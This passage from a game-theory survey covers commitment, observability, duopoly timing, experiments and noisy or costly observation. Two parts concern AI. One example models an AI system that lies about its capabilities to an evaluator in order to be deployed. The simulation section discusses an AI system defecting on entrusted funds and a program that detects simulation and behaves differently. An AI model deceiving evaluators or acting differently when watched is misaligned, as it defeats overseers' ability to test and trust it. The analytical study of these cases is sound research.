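           |                         |
           v                         |
   (leader's action)                 |
             \                      /
              v                    v
            <payoffs of both players>
```

The leader now chooses *p*. Its action becomes a chance node that takes the value T with probability *p*, and the follower observes the policy but not the action.

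The follower's rule in this diagram gives a reply to every *p*: R if *p* is at most 2/3, and L if it is greater. The leader chooses *p* anticipating this rule, so the edge again runs from the follower's rule to the leader's, as it does when the follower sees an action. Seeing a policy is the same as seeing an action in a larger game, where the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1. Backward induction then gives *p* = 2/3 and a payoff of 11/3.

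The nearest equivalent among the primitives is adding an original node. But Mishra and colleagues add a node together with its table of probabilities, whereas the node here is a decision that has no table until the leader chooses a rule. Also, Hammond and colleagues normally assume that each node has finitely many values, so we would have to round *p* to stay within their framework, which would slightly lower the leader's payoff.

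Drawing the policy as an explicit decision is better for finding out which policy a leader should choose. It also extends easily to a follower who sees the policy imperfectly, since we can put a chance node between the policy and the follower. Drawing the policy as an intervention is better for finding out what happens to a leader who is already bound, perhaps by somebody else. If we delete the edge from the policy to the follower in the diagram above, the leader chooses *p* = 1 and gets 2. The payoff of 1 never appears, because no leader would choose to bind itself to B in secret. Somebody else might still bind it that way, as when a parliament binds a ministry to a rule and forgets to publish the rule.

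### Costs and assumptions

Solving large diagrams can take a very long time. Fox studies the basic problem of whether a player can get more than a given payoff when everyone else's policy is fixed. This is generally believed to be even harder than the NP-complete problems, because calculating the expected payoff of even a single policy can be hard in a large network. The problem is still NP-complete when the graph is close to a tree, but it becomes manageable if the player has only a few decisions and the probabilities are easy to calculate. Checking whether a set of policies is a Nash equilibrium is hard for similar reasons. The method for partly visible changes requires solving a new game at every stage.

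Visible choices can make an equilibrium easier to find. Fox shows that one can find an equilibrium without randomisation in polynomial time if the relevance graph has no loops, each decision has few observations, and best responses are easy to compute. In the running game, a visible action or a visible fixed policy breaks the loop between the two rules.

The published examples are small. The job-market game has two decisions and one chance event, and the running game has two decisions and no chance events. These examples show that the definitions give sensible answers, but not that people would behave accordingly. In the experiments on unseen moves, some players changed their behaviour when they learned only the order of play. A mechanised graph with best responses doesn't predict this change.

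Hammond and colleagues also assume that everyone knows all the payoff and probability tables. They note that this assumption could be relaxed but leave the complications aside. Partly visible interventions relax it somewhat, since a player may not know about a change. But when the method fixes that player's rule, it solves the game as if everyone shared that player's view. It does not separately represent what one player thinks another knows.

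### Players who disagree about the game

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) models players who may be wrong about the game they are playing. Each player has its own multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), or several with probabilities attached, along with beliefs about the other players' MAIDs, about what those players believe, and so on. One MAID describes the game as it really is.

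Their example is a person who tests an AI system and then decides whether to deploy it. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it reports its capabilities as high or low. It gets 1 if the person deploys it and −1 if not. The person can see the true level and is testing for honesty. Deploying an honest system is worth 1 to the person, deploying a dishonest one is worth −5, and not deploying is worth 0. The system wrongly believes that the person can't see its capabilities and that the person wants to deploy only a weak system, so it always reports low capabilities.

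The person deploys the system when its capabilities are low, because the report happens to be true, but not when they are high, because the person sees the lie. The system expects a payoff of 1 but gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and the person gets 0.9. If the system had understood the test, it would have told the truth and both would have got 1. This behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium of the real game or of the game the system thinks it is playing, so neither MAID alone would have predicted it.

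The two players' beliefs can't come from a common starting point either, because each is certain of a game that the other considers impossible. The standard approach assumes that players begin with the same probabilities and come to differ only by receiving different information.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their models have Nash equilibria if everything is finite and players have perfect recall, but they consider Nash equilibrium too weak for this setting. The person knows that the system's version of the game is wrong, so the person's plans for that version don't affect their expected payoff. The person can therefore act at random there in an equilibrium. But the system believes that this version is real, and it has no reason to expect a rational person to act at random in it.

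They propose a *recursive best response* instead. It assumes that the chain of beliefs about beliefs stops somewhere. At the bottom, a player takes the others' policies as given and chooses a best response. One level up, the next player treats that response as a known policy and responds to it. This continues until it reaches the real game. In the example, the system thinks the person expects honest reports. Such a person would deploy whenever the report is low, so the system always reports low. The real person foresees this and deploys only if the report matches what the person can see.

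The answer can depend on where the chain of reasoning stops. In the running game with unseen choices, a follower who assumes that the leader plays B will play R. A follower who reasons one level further predicts T from the leader's payoffs and plays L.

These models can also describe a leader who is wrong about whether its policy is visible. Suppose the leader thinks the follower can see its policy and commits to *p* = 0.66, but the follower sees nothing. If the follower assumes the leader knows the policy is hidden, it predicts T and plays L, and the leader gets 1.66. If the follower realises that the leader thinks the policy is visible, it can work out the 0.66 and play R, and the leader gets 3.66, the same as if the follower had seen the policy.

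## Deciding whether to choose first or second

In the running game, both players gain when the follower sees the leader's action. In matching pennies, a player who visibly moves first is sure to lose. In other games, a player gains by going first but would gain more by going second. A player has a *first-mover advantage* if it gets more from leading than from following, and a *second-mover advantage* if it gets more from following. The value of commitment instead compares leading with choosing without being seen, so it can be positive even for a player who would rather follow.

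### Two duopolies

A duopoly is a market with two sellers. Suppose first that the firms sell the same product, have no costs and choose quantities, and that the price is 1 minus their total output. A firm that produces *q* while its rival produces *x* earns *q*(1 − *q* − *x*), which is highest at *q* = (1 − *x*)/2. If neither firm sees the other's choice before making its own, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If one firm chooses first, it expects the follower to produce (1 − *q*)/2, so it earns *q*(1 − *q*)/2 and does best at *q* = 1/2. The follower then produces 1/4, and the price falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

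Now suppose that the products differ somewhat and the firms choose prices. A firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 1 − *p* + *r*/2 units. Its profit is highest at *p* = 1/2 + *r*/4. If neither firm sees the other's price before choosing, each charges 2/3. A leader expects the follower to charge 1/2 + *p*/4 and therefore earns *p*(5/4 − 7*p*/8), which is highest at *p* = 5/7, or about 0.714. The follower charges a little less, about 0.679.

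| | Each firm, unseen | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 1/9 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Prices | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.460 |

The two markets differ in the slope of the best response. When a rival produces one more unit, a firm's best quantity falls by half a unit. When a rival charges 1 more, a firm's best price rises by 0.25. Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* if the best response falls as the rival's action rises, and *strategic complements* if it rises. The terms come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's *Multimarket Oligopoly*.

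### Why it can pay to follow

In the equilibrium where neither firm sees the other's choice, each firm's action is already the best one against its rival's. A small change therefore costs the leader almost nothing directly, and whether it raises the leader's profit depends on how the follower reacts. A quantity leader wants the follower to produce less, so it has to produce more itself, which lowers the price the follower gets. A price leader wants the follower to charge more, so it has to raise its own price, which sends customers to the follower. The follower then undercuts the leader and sells 0.679 units to the leader's 0.625.

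The price leader still does no worse than when neither firm sees the other's price before choosing, because it could charge 2/3 and the follower's best reply would be 2/3. It charges more only because that earns it slightly more. The same argument works in any two-player game where the equilibrium without observation involves no randomising and the follower has a single best reply to each action. It fails in matching pennies because the leader needs to randomise, and the follower sees the result before choosing.

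Esther Gal-Or proved in 1985 that in a broad class of two-player games with identical players, the slope of the players' best-response functions determines whether the leader or the follower earns more. In *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, von Stengel (2010) found that under fairly mild conditions, the follower in a symmetric game earns either more than the leader or less than each player would earn if they moved simultaneously.

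The rule is less reliable when the firms differ. Amir and Stepanova show in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership* that a firm with a large enough cost lead over its rival does better by going first, even when the firms choose prices. Private information can also reverse the usual ranking. In Gal-Or's *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (1987), the quantity leader knows something about demand that the follower tries to infer from the leader's output. The leader produces less to make demand look weak. The follower is not misled, but the leader still has to restrict its output, and in a wide range of cases it earns less than the follower.

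Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, study owners who let managers choose quantities. Before the managers choose, each owner can publicly instruct its manager to maximise profit plus a credit for every unit sold. Every owner except the leader's does so. In the two-firm market above, the follower's credit is 1/3 per unit, and the leader then earns 1/18 and the follower 1/12. The follower earns more because its owner has already committed to an aggressive reply.

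Adding firms can make committing first worse than choosing simultaneously. If four firms choose quantities one after another, they produce 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the first earns 1/32. If all four chose simultaneously, each would earn 1/25. The first firm can no longer secure that profit by producing its simultaneous-choice quantity, because the remaining firms still choose one after another.

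### Announcing when to choose

So far somebody else has set the order. Hamilton and Slutsky (1988), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, made it part of the game. In one of their two versions, play goes as follows:

1. Each firm announces "early" or "late" without knowing the other's announcement. The announcements are binding.
2. Both firms learn what the other announced.
3. They choose their actions in that order. If they announced the same period, they choose unseen.

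In the quantity market, each firm does better by announcing "early", whatever the other firm announces. Announcing "early" earns a firm 1/9 instead of 1/16 if its rival announces "early", and 1/8 instead of 1/9 if its rival announces "late". Both firms therefore announce "early" and choose their quantities at the same time.

In the price market, a firm wants to be late if its rival is early (0.460 against 0.444) and early if its rival is late (0.446 against 0.444). Two equilibria involve no randomisation, one with each firm as leader. Both firms prefer either of these to choosing without seeing the other's choice, but each would like the other to lead. In a third equilibrium, both firms randomise. Each announces "early" only about 11 percent of the time, because the leader's gain is so small compared with the follower's, and both wait in 79 percent of cases.

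In the running game, the players agree on who should lead. Since either may now lead, we call them the row player, who chooses T or B, and the column player, who chooses L or R. If the row player announces "early" and the column player announces "late", they reach BR and get 3 and 2. Every other pair of announcements leads to TL, where they get 2 and 1. So the row player can't do worse by announcing "early", nor can the column player by announcing "late".

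The players would disagree about the order of play if an early player could show its policy but hide the action drawn from it. The row player would want to go first and play T with probability 2/3, which would give it 11/3 and the column player 2/3 if the column player waited. But the column player can get 1 by also announcing "early" and choosing without seeing the row player's policy. The row player then gets 2, less than the 3 it would get if an early player could show only its action.

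Best responses can also rise over one range and fall over another. *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (2010) adds this case to Hamilton and Slutsky's framework. Contests are the usual example. Suppose two people spend effort to win a prize worth 2 to the stronger and 1 to the weaker, and each wins with a probability equal to their share of the total effort. Near equilibrium, the weaker contestant responds to more effort from the other by spending less, while the stronger responds by spending more.

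| | Stronger gets | Weaker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose unseen | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Stronger leads | 1 | 0 |
| Weaker leads | 9/8 | 1/8 |

The weaker contestant always prefers to choose its effort first, and the stronger then prefers to choose second. The weaker makes a modest effort, the stronger responds with less effort than it would have made if both had chosen simultaneously, and both are better off.

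### Committing without knowing whether the other has committed

In Hamilton and Slutsky's other version, a firm can move early only by committing to an action, without knowing whether its rival is also moving early. A firm that waits sees any action its rival has committed to, then chooses its own. If both firms wait, each chooses without seeing the other's action.

This reverses the prediction for the quantity market. There are three equilibria without randomisation: either firm commits to 1/2 while the other waits and replies with 1/4, or both commit to 1/3. Hamilton and Slutsky set aside the last one, leaving the two with a leader, because committing to 1/3 is *weakly dominated* by waiting. A firm that waits and then plays its best reply never does worse than one that commits to 1/3, and it does better if the rival commits to some other quantity.

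If both firms try to lead by producing 1/2, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. An early announcement carried no such risk, because a firm learned of a clash before it chose its quantity. The theory does not determine which of two identical firms should wait.

### Experiments on chosen timing

In *To commit or not to commit*, Huck, Müller and Normann (1999) tested the version with committed actions. Thirty students in Berlin acted as firms for 30 rounds, with a new random partner each round. The price was 30 minus total output, each unit cost 6 to make, and the students could choose whole quantities from 3 to 15. Two firms that choose without seeing each other's output should each produce 8 and earn 64. A leader should produce 12 and earn 72, while its follower should produce 6 and earn 36.

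The students committed early 61 percent of the time, but only one early choice in ten was 12, the predicted choice for a leader. About a quarter were 8 and another quarter were 10. Some of the 10s may reflect an equilibrium in which both firms randomise between committing to 10 and waiting. In 24 of the 445 markets (5.4 percent), a leader and a follower both behaved as predicted, and this share did not grow with experience.

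One reason is how the followers responded. Their best reply falls by half a unit for each unit the leader adds, but in the last 15 rounds their actual replies rose by 0.44, in effect turning strategic substitutes into complements. When the leader committed to 12, followers typically produced about 10 instead of 6. At 10, the follower earns 20 instead of 36, and the leader earns 24 instead of 72. Over the whole experiment, students who committed to 12 earned an average of 33, compared with 59 for those who committed to 8.

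A simpler version, with 40 new students and only the quantities 6, 8 and 12, produced similar results. Leadership emerged in 5 percent of markets, while in 45 percent both firms produced 8. The students rarely clashed, so difficulty agreeing on a leader can't be the main explanation for why leadership was rare. In 27 cases one firm committed to 12 and the other waited, but only ten of those followers gave way and produced 6.

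Huck and colleagues think that followers dislike earning so much less than the leader. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, instead assume that players think only a few steps ahead and differ in how many. For realistic numbers of steps, their model rules out the predicted leadership, and leaders choose quantities between 8 and 12. This fits the early choices well. It explains the followers' choices less convincingly, because followers could see the leader's quantity and had nothing left to predict. The model also has to include players who make random errors to account for the data.

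Identical firms may be a bad place to look for leaders. The theorists Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens argued that the firm with lower costs should lead, because committing early is less risky for it. In *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) gave one firm a unit cost of 6 and the other 8. The low-cost firm led in 94 of 300 markets and the high-cost firm in 53, while both committed early in 107. Low-cost firms that committed early produced 9.0 on average, far below the predicted 13 and almost exactly the quantity expected when neither firm sees the other's choice. Followers punished large quantities less than in Berlin, though few leaders chose large quantities.

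*Endogenous Timing in Duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2005) studied announced timing, where theory predicts that identical firms all choose "early" and earn the same, so neither envy nor confusion over who leads should stop them. Yet among 50 students with changing partners, the share of early announcements was 57 percent in the first ten rounds and only 72 percent in the last ten. It stayed near 50 percent among 20 students who kept the same partner. In the Berlin experiment, where theory predicts the opposite pattern of play, the share had been 56 percent at first and 62 percent at the end, so a change of rules that reverses the prediction barely affected the students' timing.

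Part of the reason is that a leader would earn less than firms that chose at the same time. At the average quantities of the last ten rounds with changing partners, a leader would earn about 53 and its follower 51, while two early firms would earn 57 each and two late firms 60 each. A student who expected this had reason to match the other's announcement, early or late. *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (2006), the published version of the work, describes the game the students actually faced as closer to a coordination game with two equilibria. The experimenters also suspect that some people just like to put off a decision.

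Games in which firms choose prices should suit people who like to wait, and they remove the conflict between leadership and fairness. *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (Fonseca, 2019) used the version with committed actions, with a demand curve like the one above and unit costs of 2 and 8. Both firms gain if either leads, and the low-cost firm is again the natural leader.

| Who chose early | Changing partners | Same partner |
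|---|---|---|
| Low-cost firm only | 23% | 44% |
| High-cost firm only | 10% | 5% |
| Both | 6% | 8% |
| Neither | 61% | 43% |

Leadership was no more common when firms chose prices. With changing partners, one firm led in 33 percent of markets, compared with 49 percent in the quantity experiment with unequal costs. With fixed partners, the share was also 49 percent, and the leader was nearly always the low-cost firm. Most pairs with changing partners waited. They lost little by waiting, since by the formulas above leading would raise the low-cost firm's profit by less than half a percent, and a firm that waits doesn't have to guess what its rival will do. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether people would lead for a worthwhile reward.

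The order matters much more in the market that *Sequential Price Setting* (Heggedal, Helland and Moen, 2023) studies. In theory, moving from simultaneous to sequential pricing should raise prices to the monopoly level, at least in the symmetric equilibrium. The laboratory results strongly supported the predicted direction of the change, although some players kept their prices low.

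## Checking that the first choice is seen

So far the follower has seen the leader's choice either perfectly or not at all, but most real observers see it imperfectly. A firm hears rumours about a rival's new factory, a burglar pays someone to watch the patrols, and a shopper guesses a store's pricing policy from a few visits. Depending on its kind, a tiny flaw in what the follower sees can eliminate the whole value of commitment to the leader, and a large one may not reduce it at all.

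### Bagwell's argument

Suppose that in the running game the follower receives a signal, "T" or "B", that is wrong one time in a hundred. Then BR is not an equilibrium. A follower who is sure that the leader plays B will treat a signal of "T" as one of the rare errors and play R anyway, so the leader can play T and get 4.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, generalised this argument. In an equilibrium without randomisation, the follower already knows what the leader does. It learns nothing from the signal, so it gives the same reply whatever the signal is. The leader can't influence that reply and therefore chooses as if its choice were unseen. This leaves only the equilibria of the game with unseen choices, which in the running game means TL and a payoff of 2 for the leader. The argument holds whether the signal is wrong one time in ten or one time in a million.

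Bagwell assumed that there are finitely many actions and signals, that the follower has a single best reply to each action, and that every signal can follow every action. The last assumption matters. Suppose that B always produces the signal "B", while T produces "T" 99% of the time and "B" otherwise. A follower who sees "T" then knows that the leader played T, and replies with L. A leader who switches from B to T gets 2 with probability 99% and 4 with probability 1%, an average of 2.02, so it prefers to stay at B and get 3. BR remains an equilibrium as long as T produces the signal "B" no more than half the time.

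If the errors are reversed, so that B sometimes looks like T but T never looks like B, the follower can dismiss "T" as a false alarm and BR fails. A leader can still profit from commitment if the observer sometimes misses breaches, but not if the observer sometimes reports breaches that never happened.

### Two more equilibria

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the commitment outcome when the noise is small. The running game has such an equilibrium, as well as a second mixed one close to TL.

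As an earlier section noted, the follower should obey such a signal when *p* is between about 0.02 and 0.995. The follower is indifferent when the odds that the leader played T are 2 to 1. After a signal of "T", the odds are 0.99*p* to 0.01(1 − *p*), which gives the lower limit, *p* = 2/101. After a signal of "B", the odds are 0.01*p* to 0.99(1 − *p*), which gives the upper limit, *p* = 198/199.

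The leader gains 1 directly by switching from B to T, but the switch lowers the probability of a "B" signal from 0.99 to 0.01. The leader gets 2 more if the follower plays R instead of L. If *d* is the follower's probability of playing R after "B" minus that after "T", the change in signal probabilities reduces the leader's expected payoff by 2 × 0.98 × *d*. The leader is willing to randomise only if this loss equals the direct gain of 1, so *d* must be about 0.51.

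The follower must therefore randomise after one of the signals, and it can be indifferent after only one of them at a time. That gives the two mixed equilibria below the pure one:

| Leader plays T | Follower plays R after "T" | Follower plays R after "B" | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | Never | 2 | 1 |
| 99.5% of the time | Never | 51% of the time | 2.01 | 0.995 |
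| 2% of the time | 49% of the time | Always | 2.99 | 1.96 |

In the last row, the leader plays T just often enough to make the signal worth reading. Two out of three "T" signals are then true, and the follower acts on about half of them, which is enough to keep the leader from playing T more often.

With an error rate *e*, the required difference is *d* = 1/(2(1 − 2*e*)). It can't exceed 1, so when signals are wrong more than a quarter of the time, both mixed equilibria disappear and only TL is left. In the better mixed equilibrium, the leader's payoff falls from 2.99 at an error rate of 1 percent to 2.875 at 10 percent and 2.5 at 25 percent.

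### Which equilibrium to expect

In the running game, both players do best in the last row, which is a reason to expect that outcome. Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a general theory for choosing among equilibria, and in Bagwell's game it selects the one near the commitment outcome. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to several leaders and followers. At least one subgame perfect outcome survives a little noise, except when there are special coincidences among the payoffs, though others may not.

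However, TL is the sturdier equilibrium, because each player would lose by moving away from it alone. In the mixed equilibrium, the leader is indifferent between T and B, so it has no reason to play T exactly 2 percent of the time. If it plays T less often than that, the follower should ignore the signal, and the equilibrium breaks down.

A little doubt about the leader helps more than deliberate randomising. Suppose the leader chooses B but ends up playing T by accident 3 percent of the time. A signal of "T" is then true about three times in four, so the follower acts on it. Knowing this, the leader wants to choose B. The same is true for any chance of an accident above 2/101, or if there is the same chance that the leader has unusual aims and always plays T.

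Bagwell's result requires a follower so certain of the leader's action that information about it is worthless. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, consider this assumption too strong for most real situations, where a follower may doubt the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also analyse a follower who either sees the leader's action clearly or sees nothing, while the leader knows only the probability *s* that the follower sees it. In the running game, the leader plays B whenever *s* is above one half. In their own example, the leader commits if *s* is at least three quarters, plays as if unseen if *s* is at most two thirds, and has to randomise in between.

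If the follower sees the leader's choice clearly 60 percent of the time, the leader still gets the full payoff of 3, because a follower who has seen the leader play T can't dismiss it as an error. With a signal that is right 99 percent of the time, TL is the only pure equilibrium.

### An experiment with envelopes

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The leader's payoffs were the same as in the running game, with each point worth 1.60 marks. The follower earned 4.80 marks at TL, 3.20 at TR, 2.40 at BR and 0.80 at BL. The follower still did best by answering T with L and B with R, but earned twice as much at TL as at BR, so the players disagreed about which of the two outcomes was better, unlike in the running game.

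Forty students took part at each of three levels of noise, half of them as leaders. They played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions, a sticker showing the leader's action went into an envelope, and a draw from 100 numbered chips determined whether the signal written on the outside was true. Another 22 students played ten rounds at the highest level of noise.

| Signal wrong | Leaders playing B in first round | In last round | Over all rounds |
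|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1 time in 100 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 1 time in 10 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 1 time in 10, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, no leader plays B. When one signal in ten was wrong, inexperienced leaders came fairly close to this, but they moved away from it as they learned. When one signal in a hundred was wrong, almost all leaders ended up playing B. They did so even more often than leaders whose actions were fully visible. Some of the fully visible leaders switched to T after a few rounds for no apparent reason, and Huck and Müller suspect they were bored.

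In the mixed equilibrium near the commitment outcome, leaders in this game play B 99 percent of the time at the lower error rate and 90 percent at the higher one. Play in the last rounds of the second and fourth groups is consistent with this, although the numbers are small.

It describes the followers less well. After a signal of "T", they should have played R 49 percent of the time at the lower error rate, but did so in only 4 of 18 cases. At the higher error rate, they should have played R 37.5 percent of the time, but did so in only 10 of 84. Most acted as if the signal were true. This was sensible, because enough leaders kept playing T that a "T" signal was more likely to be true than false, even in the last round. The students' behaviour looks more like Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's doubtful follower than like two players randomising in exact proportions.

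The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), reports results for four levels of signal quality and again finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

### Noise in a market with a continuum of quantities

A firm can usually choose from a range of quantities, and a rival's estimate of its output is more likely to be slightly wrong than very wrong. Maggi adapted Bagwell's result to such a market in 1999. If neither firm randomises, the leader again produces what it would have produced if its rival could not observe its output.

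Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, show that the leader nevertheless keeps nearly all of its advantage in Maggi's market under these conditions:

- The firms are identical, and their profits vary smoothly with the quantities. When one firm produces more, the other's best quantity falls, but by less than the first firm's increase.
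- The signal always falls within a band around the true quantity. Every signal inside the band is possible, those near its edges are rare, and the edges never move down when the quantity rises.
- The band is narrow at every quantity.
- The firms play a *sequential equilibrium*. Roughly, this is a limit of patterns of play in which every relevant set of signals has some chance of occurring and each player responds to it almost optimally.

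The last condition extends the idea behind subgame perfection to players who can't see everything that has happened. It requires the follower to respond sensibly even to signals it did not expect. A signal near 1/2 can come only from a quantity near 1/2, so the follower must choose something close to its best reply to 1/2. The leader can therefore produce its ideal quantity and be sure of roughly the right response.

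In the quantity market of the previous section, the leader's profit then approaches 1/8 instead of 1/9 as the band narrows. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that one equilibrium preserves the leader's advantage, whereas here every sequential equilibrium does.

These equilibria must involve randomisation when the band is narrow. If the follower were certain that the leader produces 1/2, the leader could cut its output slightly, and almost all the signals would still be ones the follower expected. The follower would barely react, so the leader would gain by moving back toward the quantity it would choose if its output were unseen.

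The result depends on the band. If any signal could follow any quantity, as in Bagwell's model, the follower could attribute every unexpected signal to noise, and requiring a sequential equilibrium would not rule out any equilibria.

### Paying to look

A follower may be able to see the leader's action perfectly but have to pay for it. Suppose that looking costs *c* in the running game. A follower who would otherwise play R gains 1 by looking whenever the leader has played T, so looking is worthwhile if *p* is at least *c*. A follower who would otherwise play L gains 2 whenever the leader has played B, so looking is worthwhile if 2(1 − *p*) is at least *c*. When *c* is below two thirds, there are three equilibria:

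- The leader always plays T, and the follower plays L without looking. They get 2 and 1.
- The leader plays T with probability 1 − *c*/2. The follower looks half the time and otherwise plays L. They get 2 and 1 − *c*/2.
- The leader plays T with probability *c*. The follower looks half the time and otherwise plays R. They get 3 and 2 − 2*c*.

In the third equilibrium, a leader who plays T gets 2 if the follower looks and 4 if it doesn't. The average is 3, the same as the leader gets from B. The leader therefore keeps the whole value of committing to an action. If *c* is less than one half, the follower is also better off than at TL.

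Only the first equilibrium is pure. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Várdy proved in 2004 that the value of commitment disappears in every pure equilibrium, however small the cost of observing the first choice. The reason is much like Bagwell's, in that the second player already knows what the first will choose in a pure equilibrium and so won't pay to see it.

*The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) reaches a stronger result for many standard games, including markets in which firms choose quantities or prices. If looking has a small cost, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not look at all. The third equilibrium above does not contradict this, because it needs a leader who is willing to randomise.

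In the quantity market, the leader is not willing. Suppose the follower looks with probability *k* and produces (1 − *q*)/2 after seeing quantity *q*, and otherwise produces some fixed amount *y*. The leader then earns

*q*(1 − *q* − *k*(1 − *q*)/2 − (1 − *k*)*y*).

For any *k* and *y*, this profit rises with *q* to a single peak and then falls, so the leader always chooses the quantity at the peak. The follower can work out that quantity and has no reason to pay to see it. When the follower doesn't look, both firms produce 1/3. In the running game there is no action between T and B, so the leader can be indifferent between the two and remain unpredictable.

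Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational. In quantal response equilibrium, one model of such players, they choose better actions more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. The follower therefore cannot be certain what the leader chose without looking, and can learn something by doing so.

The type of signal the follower can buy may also matter. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse studies contests in which the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, as when a litigant decides how much to spend on investigators. If the leader is the favourite, there is an equilibrium in which it randomises its effort and earns more than it would from a fully visible choice. But the noise in this model is unusual, because a signal that fails to show the leader's actual effort shows one drawn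 from the leader's own lottery over efforts. The leader therefore influences the errors, and the result may not hold if the leader couldn't influence them.

### Simulating the other player

If a player is a computer program, its opponent may be able to run a copy and see what it does. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. The player that can be simulated is in the leader's position, but it doesn't know whether the other player has run the simulation.

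In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses the $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble is too likely to defect, so Alice walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble defects only 7 percent of the time. Alice simulates the system five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

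This equilibrium resembles the third one in the running game. The follower's expected gain from checking equals the payoff it gives up to check. Between certain critical values, changing the amount given up changes how often the leader misbehaves but not how often the follower checks. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if committing to an action would have benefited both players, and certain ties don't arise, then simulation that reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both.

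Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it. One of their examples changes the running game by lowering each of the leader's payoffs by 1 and giving the follower 2 at TL and 1 at BR instead of the reverse. Giving the follower a free and voluntary chance to look adds an equilibrium that leads to BR, which is worse for the follower than TL. If somebody pays the follower to look, TL is no longer an equilibrium outcome.

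In another example, two people could start a profitable business, but one of them has to protect the proceeds with a password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, the first refuses to take part, and both miss out on the profit.

These simulations reveal the action itself, including the result of any random draw. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, look at simulations that reveal only the policy. In the running game, this removes the benefit completely. The leader would choose between just two policies:

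1. A follower who looks plays R as long as *p* is at most 2/3, so any lower *p* gives the leader less than *p* = 2/3 does.
2. Above 2/3, a follower who looks plays L, and the leader does best with *p* = 1.
3. L is a best response to both of these policies, so the follower can play L without looking and save the cost.

The follower therefore never pays to see the leader's policy, and the players end up at TL. The leader gets 11/3 if the policy is visible for free, but 2 if seeing it costs the follower anything. This happens because the leader can make the follower indifferent, which leaves the follower with no gain from looking to cover the cost.

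Kovařík and colleagues find the same problem in a simple trust game like Alice's, but show that seeing the policy can help if she has a good intermediate option. In their version, if Alice trusts fully, each side gains 20 when the system cooperates, and Alice loses 100 and the system's owner gains 100 when it defects. Partial trust lowers these amounts to 10 and 25. If Alice looks, the system must now cooperate about 88 percent of the time to get her full trust, instead of 83 percent, because at lower rates she would switch to partial trust. At 88 percent she gains on average. The owner sometimes deploys a system that always defects, which gives Alice a reason to look. If looking lowers her payoff by 2, the owner does this 8 percent of the time, and both sides still come out ahead.

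When privacy matters, both players can be better off if the partner sees only the policy rather than the action. For example, a partner who learns that a program picks its password at random still doesn't know the password.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), all the players can simulate their situation together, and the simulated players can run simulations of their own. The paper proves that this is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly with future payoffs discounted, so cooperation can arise for the same reasons it does in repeated games.

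All of this requires the simulation to be faithful. As the 2023 paper notes, the other side might hand over fake source code, and a capable program might notice that it is being simulated and behave differently.

### Learning a policy from past plays

Followers often can't observe a leader's policy directly and have to estimate it from the leader's past actions. Muthukumar and Sahai study a follower who doesn't know the leader's payoffs, sees *N* independent draws from the leader's policy, and responds as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities.

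Suppose the leader in the running game commits to *p* = 2/3, the best policy when the follower knows *p* exactly. The follower plays R if it has seen T less than two thirds of the time, and L if it has seen T more often. In a large sample, the observed frequency of T is about equally likely to fall on either side of 2/3, so the leader gets 11/3 about half the time and 5/3 the other half. More observations bring the estimate closer to 2/3 but still leave it on the wrong side about half the time.

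The leader can protect itself by playing T less often:

| Plays the follower has seen | Leader's payoff at *p* = 2/3 | Best *p* | Leader's payoff at best *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.55 | 0.36 | 3.30 |
| 100 | 2.63 | 0.55 | 3.53 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 0.62 | 3.62 |

With 1,000 observations, a leader that keeps to 2/3 still gets about one point less than the theoretical 3.67. A leader that moves back to 0.62 gets only 0.05 less.

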